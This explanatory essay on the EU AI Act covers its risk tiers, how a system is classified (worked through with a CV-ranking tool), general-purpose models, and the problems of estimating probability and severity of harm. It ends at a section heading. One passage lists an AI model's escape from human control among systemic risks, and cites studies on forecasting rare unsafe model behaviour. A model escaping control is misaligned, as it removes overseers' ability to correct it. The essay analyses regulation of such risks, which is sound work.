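# Risk tiers in the EU AI Act and the case for covering systemic and catastrophic risks

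## The AI Act and what it means by risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. It sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. An early commentary published by Stanford Law School, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), described the draft as a "product safety regime" built on four categories of risk, a description that still fits most of the text.

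The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, negotiated over the draft for about three years. They reached a compromise in December 2023, and Parliament voted for it on 13 March 2024. The final text is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. As Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, most regulators elsewhere had issued only ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

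Parliament and Council spread the start dates of the Act's duties over three years, then moved some of them in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes these changes as the first formal amendments to the Act. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin in 2027 and 2028. The amendments did not change the Act's basic method of sorting by risk.

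### Providers and deployers

Most duties under the Act fall on two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The European Commission's FAQ *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a firm that develops a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). A bank that builds its own tool and uses it in-house is both. Someone who asks a chatbot for holiday ideas is neither, since the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

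An American or Chinese company that places a system on the EU market has the same duties as a European one. The Act exempts research, development and prototyping before release, as well as systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

The rules on human oversight of high-risk systems divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that a person can supervise it, and must tell the deployer how much supervision it needs. The deployer must follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, argue that this arrangement assumes one actor develops the AI, another uses it, and both know what it is for. They add that this assumption fails for general-purpose AI, which has no single purpose.

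### A law on the model of toys and lifts

The arrangement comes from EU product law. Since 2008 the EU has had a common template, the New Legislative Framework, for laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties the AI rules to the same template.

EU legislators set "essential requirements", which are general statements of what a safe product must achieve. European standards bodies, which are private organisations, work out the technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the product meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For some products an independent body licensed by a national authority does the checking, and for others the manufacturer does it alone. After that, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product, which can then circulate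 in every member state. National market surveillance authorities monitor products already on sale.

A high-risk AI system goes through the same sequence. Before selling the CV-screening tool, the firm must show that the tool's risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity meet the Act's requirements. If the firm follows the official European standards, authorities presume that it complies. If it later makes a substantial change to the tool or its purpose, it must repeat the assessment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the Commission's draft with four decades of such product regimes. They thought it sensible to vary the rules by level of risk, but found provisions with legal effects that few readers would expect.

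The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as a product, like a lift, partly because of the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. It has no general power to make human rights law, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it a wide power to remove obstacles to trade between member states. The Act rests mainly on that article, though a few rules on police use of biometric systems and on assessing individuals for law enforcement rest on Article 16, which concerns data protection. Some governments had begun to consider their own AI laws, and legislators worried that developers would face different rules in each country. The Act's stated purpose therefore begins with the functioning of the internal market, and member states may not add restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly permits them.

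### Adding fundamental rights

Product law traditionally protects health and safety. The AI Act also protects the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and a fair trial. A CV-screening tool, for example, is unlikely to injure anyone, but it may reject women or older people more often than equally good candidates who are male or younger, and a test for physical safety would not detect that.

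The Act adds protections for fundamental rights at several points in its procedure. Providers must consider risks to rights as well as safety in their risk management. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the result. Authorities that already enforce rights, such as protection against discrimination, can demand a provider's documentation. A court or an independent authority must approve police use of live facial recognition in public, which is allowed only in narrow cases.

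Kaminski and Selbst point out, however, that the Act gives people no individual right of redress. A rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the decision, but anyone who wants compensation has to go to court under other law, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law.

Several scholars doubt that the two halves fit together. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the result a hybrid of two traditions of EU law and warn that it can fail if the people who apply it overlook how differently those traditions work. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* contrasts the toy safety rules, which contain limit values and lists of forbidden substances, with the AI Act, which has almost no numerical criteria. Kaminski and Selbst also worry that a law that reduces risk to an acceptable level assumes some harm will remain, since it is odd to call any remaining rights violations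 acceptable.

The objection seems stronger for some rights than for others. Testers can look for statistical signs of hiring discrimination before a system is sold, so a product-style check can catch at least part of it. No comparable test exists for human dignity. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, explains the mixture in less legal terms. He reads the Act as a compromise typical of a technology's early years, when lawmakers tend to tolerate some side effects in return for later benefits. He considers the assessment of fundamental rights so important because without it the Act would be only a law on safety and security.

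### Risk in Article 3 and Recital 26

Article 3 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk by combining two things, how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A rare harm can therefore be a large risk if it is severe enough, and so can a mild harm that happens very often.

The definition leaves open how to combine probability and severity. Suppose one system harms one user in a hundred, with a severity of 1 on some scale, and another harms one user in a million, with a severity of 10,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives both systems the same risk, 0.01, but ranking by severity first makes the second system riskier. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace the definition to technical risk assessment, where people expect to calculate risk, and argue that the Act as a whole implies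 the severity-first reading. The choice matters a good deal for catastrophic risks because their harm is very severe and their probability is low or unknown.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, the type and content of the AI Act's rules should follow "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate. Legislators therefore banned some practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and imposed transparency duties on certain other systems. A recital is a numbered paragraph of a law's preamble. It isn't binding by itself, but EU courts interpret a law in light of its declared purpose, so recitals still carry weight.

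The two texts use slightly different terms. Intensity is close to severity, but scope suggests the number of people a harm reaches. Article 3(2) has no separate term for that number, which presumably counts towards severity.

### Regulating risk and regulating by risk

Laws use risk in two ways that are easily confused. In what scholars call risk regulation, risk is the reason for the law or the thing the law tries to reduce. For example, a law can require every lift to have a brake against free fall without grading lifts by risk. In a risk-based approach, the level of risk determines how much regulation each case gets. A tax office takes this approach when it audits only the most suspicious returns, even though tax law is not about hazards.

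The AI Act combines risk regulation with a risk-based approach, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. It regulates risk by requiring providers of high-risk systems to identify the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. It is risk-based because a system's tier determines whether its provider has that duty. They describe three resulting strategies: avoid the risk by a ban, reduce it by requirements, or accept it and leave the system alone because the burden of rules would outweigh their benefits.

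Someone can agree that AI needs safety rules and still think that tiers are a poor way to assign them. If a requirement for high-risk systems is badly designed, providers still have to examine the risk, but if a dangerous system is put in too low a tier, nobody has to examine it unless another law requires it. Tiers can also impose duties that the danger does not justify. The 2026 amendments made corrections in both directions. Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition of a safety component because they thought the old wording put too many harmless systems in the high-risk tier. They also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

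### Systems and models

The original tiers sort AI systems, which are different from models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted) and an architecture (the structure that determines how these numbers turn an input into an output). In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that consisted of a language model, GPT-3.5, together with the chat window through which people reached it and the other software around it.

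Article 3 defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general. The wider literature also defines systems more often than models. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models. The boundary between system and model can matter in practice. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information about its practices. That remedy applied to the system, but the model, which the disputed data may have affected, stayed the same.

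One model can also be part of many systems. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on a language model that it rents from an AI company, the AI company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer. The AI company may never learn that anyone is screening CVs with its model.

### Four levels and a separate track

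The European Commission's *AI Act* overview depicts the tiers for AI systems as a pyramid. The top tier covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, such as tools for sorting CVs or scoring exams, which providers may sell only if they meet the requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Minimal-risk systems, at the broad base, have no new duties. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels because they do not regard the transparency duties as a separate level. A system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, the use that the provider declares for it.

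After the release of ChatGPT, legislators added a separate track for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Providers have to document these models, pass information on to the firms that build on them, and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's examples include help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control, none of which a provider would list as an intended purpose.

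The Act sorts AI in two ways, by declared use and by what a model can do. The first raises the question of whether tiers are a sound way to match rules to risk. The second raises the question of whether tiers can cover dangers that come from a model's abilities when nobody has declared a dangerous use.

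## How an AI system is placed in a tier

A firm that wants to sell an AI system in the EU finds the system's tier by comparing it with definitions and lists in the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the current text, which was amended in July 2026. The main aid to interpreting it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission had to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably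 use them as a starting point.

Most of the checks depend on the system's intended purpose. Under Article 3, the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation all help to determine that purpose, so a provider that advertises its product as a way to find the best applicants cannot avoid that purpose by calling the product "document software" in the manual.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores each job applicant's CV against the job description and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter is free to ignore the ranking.

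### Prohibited practices

The firm starts with Article 5, which bans nine practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Nobody may use AI to predict, from a profile alone, that a person will commit a crime.

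Four more bans concern biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a person's face or the way they walk. They cover building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and live identification by police in public places. The ninth ban covers AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

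Several bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Where national law permits it, police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They need authorisation first, though in an emergency they may start and apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. The European Commission expects most systems allowed by an exception to be high-risk, so they would still be regulated.

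The ban on sexual images depends less on declared purpose than most of the Act does. A provider also breaks it by releasing a system without adequate safeguards if that system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without much technical modification. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. An ordinary image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never intended that use.

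The CV-ranking tool passes this check. It judges people, but on their qualifications for a job they have applied for.

### Safety components and regulated products

The next check is whether the system is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already covers. Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an independent body to assess the product.

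A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. In the European Commission's household heating examples, an AI system that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The July amendments added a similar distinction to Article 6, under which systems used solely for convenience, efficiency and similar non-safety purposes do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

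Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows official standards assess its own product instead of going to an independent body. The Commission's draft treats AI safety components in those products as high-risk, whichever procedure the manufacturer uses. The Parliament and Council confirm that the manufacturer may keep using self-assessment.

Two high-risk systems can also have quite different duties. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as civil aviation law. Those laws have to incorporate the Act's requirements instead. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

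None of this concerns the CV-ranking tool, which is neither a regulated product nor a part of one.

### The listed uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists particular uses, and under Article 6(2) only those uses are high-risk. For example, being used in education does not by itself make a school's timetable software high-risk.

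Under employment, the list includes AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The CV-ranking tool clearly fits, even though the recruiter has the final say. The European Commission considers it enough that a tool appreciably influences the decision, and a provider cannot leave the tier simply by requiring a human reviewer. This seems right, because a recruiter with 500 applications and a list of the top five will rarely read the other 495.

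Similar AI systems can fall into different tiers depending on who uses them. A system that an employment agency uses to rank jobseekers for its vacancies is high-risk, but one that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not. A tool that helps applicants rewrite their CVs is also outside the high-risk list, although it may well affect who gets an interview.

### The exit for listed systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

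- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Lawyers can disagree about whether these four conditions are the whole test. Gasiola and colleagues describe them as signs that a system poses no significant risk, with no general criteria behind them. The Commission treats them as a complete list and sees no room for a separate risk assessment. The Commission's reading fits the text better, because Article 6 lets it add conditions, a power that would be of little use if providers could already rely on their own reasons. On this reading, a provider at this step only has to describe the system's task correctly and does not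 estimate the probability or severity of harm.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The CV-ranking tool appears to do this to every applicant. It would fail the four conditions anyway, because the Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or evaluating a specific case as a preparatory task.

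Splitting the tool into modules would not help either. If one module extracts skills from the CVs, another scores them and another sorts the list, the Commission's draft treats the combination as a single system.

### The CV tool with one fact changed

If the tool only converts CVs to one layout and sorts degrees into standard categories, and the recruiter reads every application, the provider can use the exemption from the high-risk tier even though the tool is used in recruitment. The Commission gives a nearly identical example, a system that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, and it is arguably both.

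If the reformatting tool also predicts from each applicant's job history how long that person would stay, it is profiling applicants and is high-risk again, however little weight the recruiter gives the prediction. Profiling people other than the applicants has the same effect. In another of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to look for departures from its usual hiring decisions. That use could qualify for the exit, but the system stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

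Finally, suppose the firm adds a video interview in which the tool infers nervousness or enthusiasm from the applicant's face and voice. Article 5 bans inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" and does not mention applicants, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret "workplace" to include hiring. On that interpretation, the tool moves from the high-risk tier to the banned one, and documentation and human review cannot make it legal.

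The answer could be different if the tool inferred emotions from the wording of typed answers. The Commission regards the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of a text. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, but the ban in Article 5 does not repeat that limit, so a provider that relied on the tool's use of text alone to avoid the ban would be taking a legal risk. Even if the ban did not apply, the tool would still be high-risk because it evaluates candidates.

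### Transparency duties and the remainder

The transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are a separate check. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that other software can detect. Providers of generative systems already on the market had four more months to add the marks.

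A system can have transparency duties and high-risk duties at the same time. If the CV-ranking tool puts questions to applicants through a chatbot, the firm must meet the high-risk requirements and also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. The Commission's pyramid is misleading because it gives each system one level. A set of separate questions would be more accurate, since a "yes" to one often leaves the others open. A system can also be both a regulated product and a listed use, in which case the provider follows the product law's assessment procedure. If the system contains a general-purpose AI model, the model's provider also has duties under the separate track.

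The Act leaves systems that match none of these descriptions almost unregulated. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the July amendments weakened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Other laws also apply, so the reformatting tool, for instance, must comply with data protection law.

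### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

The provider makes nearly all tier decisions itself. If it claims an exemption from the high-risk tier, it must document its reasons before the system goes on sale, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register.

A provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III does not have to document that decision or register the system, because Article 6(4) covers only systems that Annex III lists. If a firm presented its CV-ranking tool as general document management, the tool would not appear in the EU database. Authorities can look up systems whose providers claimed the Article 6(3) exemption, but they would have to discover this one through a complaint or their own inspection.

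National market surveillance authorities can review a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that chose a lower tier to avoid those requirements. The maximum fine under Article 99 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, whichever amount is higher. A provider that classifies its system too high pays no fine but does pay for assessments and documentation that the law does not require, so providers have a reason to choose a lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers adjust a system's measurable features, or the method of measuring risk, to get a lower classification.

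Early estimates of the share of high-risk systems varied widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI sorted 106 company AI systems under the draft law and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Both figures predate the final text of the exit and the 2026 guidelines, and 106 company systems cannot represent the whole market. The unclear share is probably the more useful finding, because it shows how often people who had studied the draft still could not classify a system.

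### Start dates

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the ninth since 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties have not begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old deadlines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

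Because standards and national authorities were behind schedule, the Parliament and Council expected that keeping the old date would raise costs significantly. These reasons concern readiness, not whether CV-ranking tools or credit scoring are less risky than legislators thought in 2024.

A provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the high-risk duties start may go on selling that type without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The firm could launch its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Software firms often update their products, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates the authorities regard as significant.

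### General-purpose assistants

The intended purpose of a CV-ranking tool is obvious, but that of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is much less so. If a recruiter pastes twenty CVs into the assistant and asks for the best five, it does the same job as the specialised tool.

The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the assistant. If the provider describes it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the assistant is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the assistant to sort CVs.

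If the provider clearly excludes recruitment in all its material, responsibility can pass to the employer. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that made the assistant its regular way of sorting applicants could need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system it did not build and cannot inspect. Many employers will probably not realise this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

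In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas describes a dispute over the Commission's approach at the first meeting of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts to which he belongs. Large AI companies object that this approach would make almost every general-purpose product high-risk, because such a product can do anything. Dantas replies that a product is not high-risk merely because it can do a high-risk task. He argues that a provider can stay outside the tier by genuinely limiting those uses, and that the companies already train their models to refuse requests for weapon instructions.

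Dantas is right about the wording of the draft, but the comparison with weapons is not very convincing. Few people have a good reason to ask for bomb-making instructions, so refusing them does little harm. A provider that blocked every request to assess a CV would also turn away jobseekers who want advice on their own, which is not a high-risk use. The draft asks for limits that the provider describes concretely and consistently, but it does not clearly require technical blocks, so a provider might formally comply while recruiters go on pasting in CVs.

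### Adding uses to the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the systems already on the list. In judging that risk, the Commission considers factors such as how many people the harm could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, whether the harm is reversible and what benefits the system brings. The Commission must review the list every year and can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.

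The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas. A companion chatbot that gives dangerous advice to lonely adults seems to fall within none of them, so the Commission could not add it, however strong the evidence of harm. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, as they did to ban AI-generated sexual images.

Within the eight areas, it is hard to compare the risk of a new use with that of the listed ones. The listed uses range from scoring exams to assessing asylum applications, and Article 7 does not specify which of them sets the minimum risk for adding a new one. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The Commission would therefore have to show that a new use is at least as risky as listed uses whose risk it has never calculated by a published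 method.

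## What can be known about a system's risk before it is used

Like the Commission, legislators had to estimate risk without an agreed method when they drew up the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and providers of high-risk systems will have to do so before they sell them. In each case, most of the evidence is missing because few people have used the system yet. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues find that reasonable people can interpret each of these, and the way of combining them, differently and reach different results for the same system.

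### Probability depends on the event

The probability of harm depends on which event is counted, and the AI Act does not specify one. Suppose an AI system causes a certain harm once in every million uses, and people use it ten million times a year. Each use has a 0.0001% probability of causing harm, but the probability of at least one harm during the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, and on average there will be ten. A provider could truthfully report either percentage. The yearly figure is more useful to an authority, which has to decide about all ten million uses at once.

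This calculation treats each use as independent, but AI errors tend to repeat. If a CV-ranking tool misreads foreign degrees and so wrongs 2% of applicants, it fails the same people at every employer that uses it. Their risk is close to 100%, even though the average is 2%. Small harms can also add up for one person. In an example from Gasiola and colleagues, most social media posts have no effect on a user's mental health and the rest have only a slight one, but the accumulated effect may be serious.

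### What a clean test rules out

If the provider runs 10,000 trials and sees no harm, it can rule out harm rates above about 3 in 10,000 with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This is because a true harm rate of p would give a clean result with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would lead to about 3,000 harms. The one-in-a-million harm from the earlier example would show up in this test only about 1% of the time, and ruling it out with the same confidence would take about three million clean trials.

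Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of real past conversations, has the new model continue them and measures how often it misbehaves. According to the paper, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Developers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias, but this would miss dangers that arise only from abilities the old conversations didn't require. The best evidence of how a model will behave, according to the paper, is private data from real use. Only the developers have that data, so an authority that wanted to check a company's estimate would depend on the company for it.

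*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to project how often a model will fail at full scale. A model may answer the same question safely on most attempts and dangerously on a few, so the method samples many answers to each test question and bases its projection on the small probabilities of a dangerous answer. This takes far fewer questions than waiting for a failure to happen, but it still relies on test questions that resemble those of real users.

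### Severity has no common unit

Physical injuries and financial losses usually leave evidence, but a loss of privacy may consist of fear that someone will misuse personal data later, or reluctance to speak freely. People also value the same loss differently, as when a house is worth more to its owner than its market price. Even when a harm is easy to describe, someone has to find out how often it happens. To measure the harm done by its CV-ranking tool, a provider would have to find out what happened to the applicants the tool ranked last.

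Property damage can be measured in money, but nobody has a price for freedom of expression or a fair trial. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission stated that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes set a sum, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But that amount does not help anyone decide whether a thousand such transfers are worse than one wrongly rejected asylum application.

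Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend an ordinal scale, such as "low, medium, high, very high", which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them. They suggest that a regulator could build one from court decisions, since a court that puts data protection above the freedom to conduct business in a particular case has ranked the two. Several scholars have developed such scales, and one proposal adds a risk matrix and a formula for weights. However, a ranking from one case may not apply to another, because the same court could put business freedom first if the data were trivial and the cost to the firm ruinous.

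Ordinal scales are also unsuitable for arithmetic. Suppose an authority numbers the four levels of severity from 1 to 4, does the same for probability and multiplies the two. A system with very high severity and low probability scores 4 × 1 = 4, while one with medium severity and high probability scores 2 × 3 = 6 and ranks higher. If the authority instead numbers the severity levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their order stays the same, but the scores become 1,000 and 30 and the ranking reverses. An ordinal scale can show that one harm is worse than another, but not how many small harms equal a large one, which an authority often needs to know.

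### Combining the two

The standard way to combine probability and severity is expected risk. For every possible harm E, one multiplies its probability P(E) by its severity s(E), then adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose severity did have a unit. A shop's chatbot gives the wrong delivery date once in 100 uses, and customers use it a million times a year. If each wrong date counts for 1 point, its expected risk is 10,000 points a year. An AI system that controls a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. If each death counts for a million points, the accident counts for a billion, and the expected risk is 1,000 points a year. By this measure, the chatbot is ten times as risky as the system that controls the plant.

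Averages are useful to an insurer that covers thousands of similar plants, because over time its losses will come close to the expected figure. They are less useful to a town with one plant, which will either have no accident or lose 1,000 people. The ranking also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of an accident were one in 10,000, the plant would score 100,000 points and rank far above the chatbot, but even a decade-long test could not distinguish that rate from the assumed one.

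A regulator can avoid part of this problem by assessing either severity or probability first. If it starts with severity, it sets aside every system whose worst harm is mild and estimates probability only for the rest. If it starts with probability, it sets aside improbable harms and then considers how severe the remaining ones are. For example, it might class a system as high-risk if its expected risk is above 500 points, but first exclude either harms below 1,000 points or harms with a probability below one in 10,000.

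| System | Probability of harm | Points per harm | Expected risk per year | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery chatbot | 1 in 100 per use | 1 | 10,000 | Set aside | High-risk |
| Chemical plant control | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 billion | 1,000 | High-risk | Set aside |

The regulator selects a different system under each order because it does not examine further any system it sets aside in the first step. If it instead selected only systems that passed both cut-offs, the order would make no difference, and it would select neither system in this example.

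Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first, partly because the ban on live facial recognition by police depends on how badly the practice interferes with rights, not on how often it goes wrong. They read the list of high-risk uses the same way, and treat the exemption in Article 6(3) as a second step that removes systems unlikely to cause harm. The Commission's draft guidelines fit this second step poorly, because providers who follow them never estimate a probability.

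They would add a balancing test that also counts the benefits of the intended purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what the regulation would cost providers, deployers and authorities. Such a test would explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

A severity-first approach keeps a regulator from dismissing a catastrophic risk just because its probability is low or unknown. Its weakness is that people can imagine a disaster involving almost any capable system. The regulator still needs some evidence that the disaster could happen, or it will end up examining almost every capable system.

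### How a provider can lower its own figure

All these choices give providers room for risk hacking. A provider can report the probability of harm per use instead of per year, or choose a severity scale on which its worst harm counts as medium. It can also choose how to interpret a test that finds no harm. After 10,000 trials without harm, it could report the observed rate of zero. It could instead assume that every possible rate was equally likely before the test, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 harms over ten million uses. Or it could report the upper end of the 95% range, which gives 3,000 harms.

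The amount of data matters too. If the provider had stopped after 100 clean trials, the observed rate would still be zero, but the upper end of the range would be about 3%, or roughly 300,000 harms. A provider that is allowed to report the observed rate therefore has a reason to test as little as possible. Requiring it to report the upper end gives it a reason to test more, because each additional clean trial lowers that figure.

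Gasiola and colleagues prefer to require estimates under several interpretations, because no single one suits every case. They warn of an incentive but do not document a provider acting on it, and the high-risk duties have not started yet. Requiring the upper-end estimate would probably be the better minimum rule, although it would be hard on small firms, which can least afford millions of trials.

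### What Article 9 requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
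- evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

Under Article 9, the provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and inform and, where appropriate, train deployers. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or by what measure. In practice the provider will judge first, and an authority may disagree later.

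Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. On a literal reading, a provider could leave out a danger it had no way of reducing, even though an authority would most want to know about that kind of danger.

Providers must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from moving it after a bad result. But the article contains no numbers, so unless a standard supplies them, the provider can set a lenient threshold from the start. There is also no established method to use instead. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) reviewed published approaches in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* and found that many remain theoretical or limited to one field, and have not been thoroughly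 tested in different kinds of organisation.

### Certifying a failure rate

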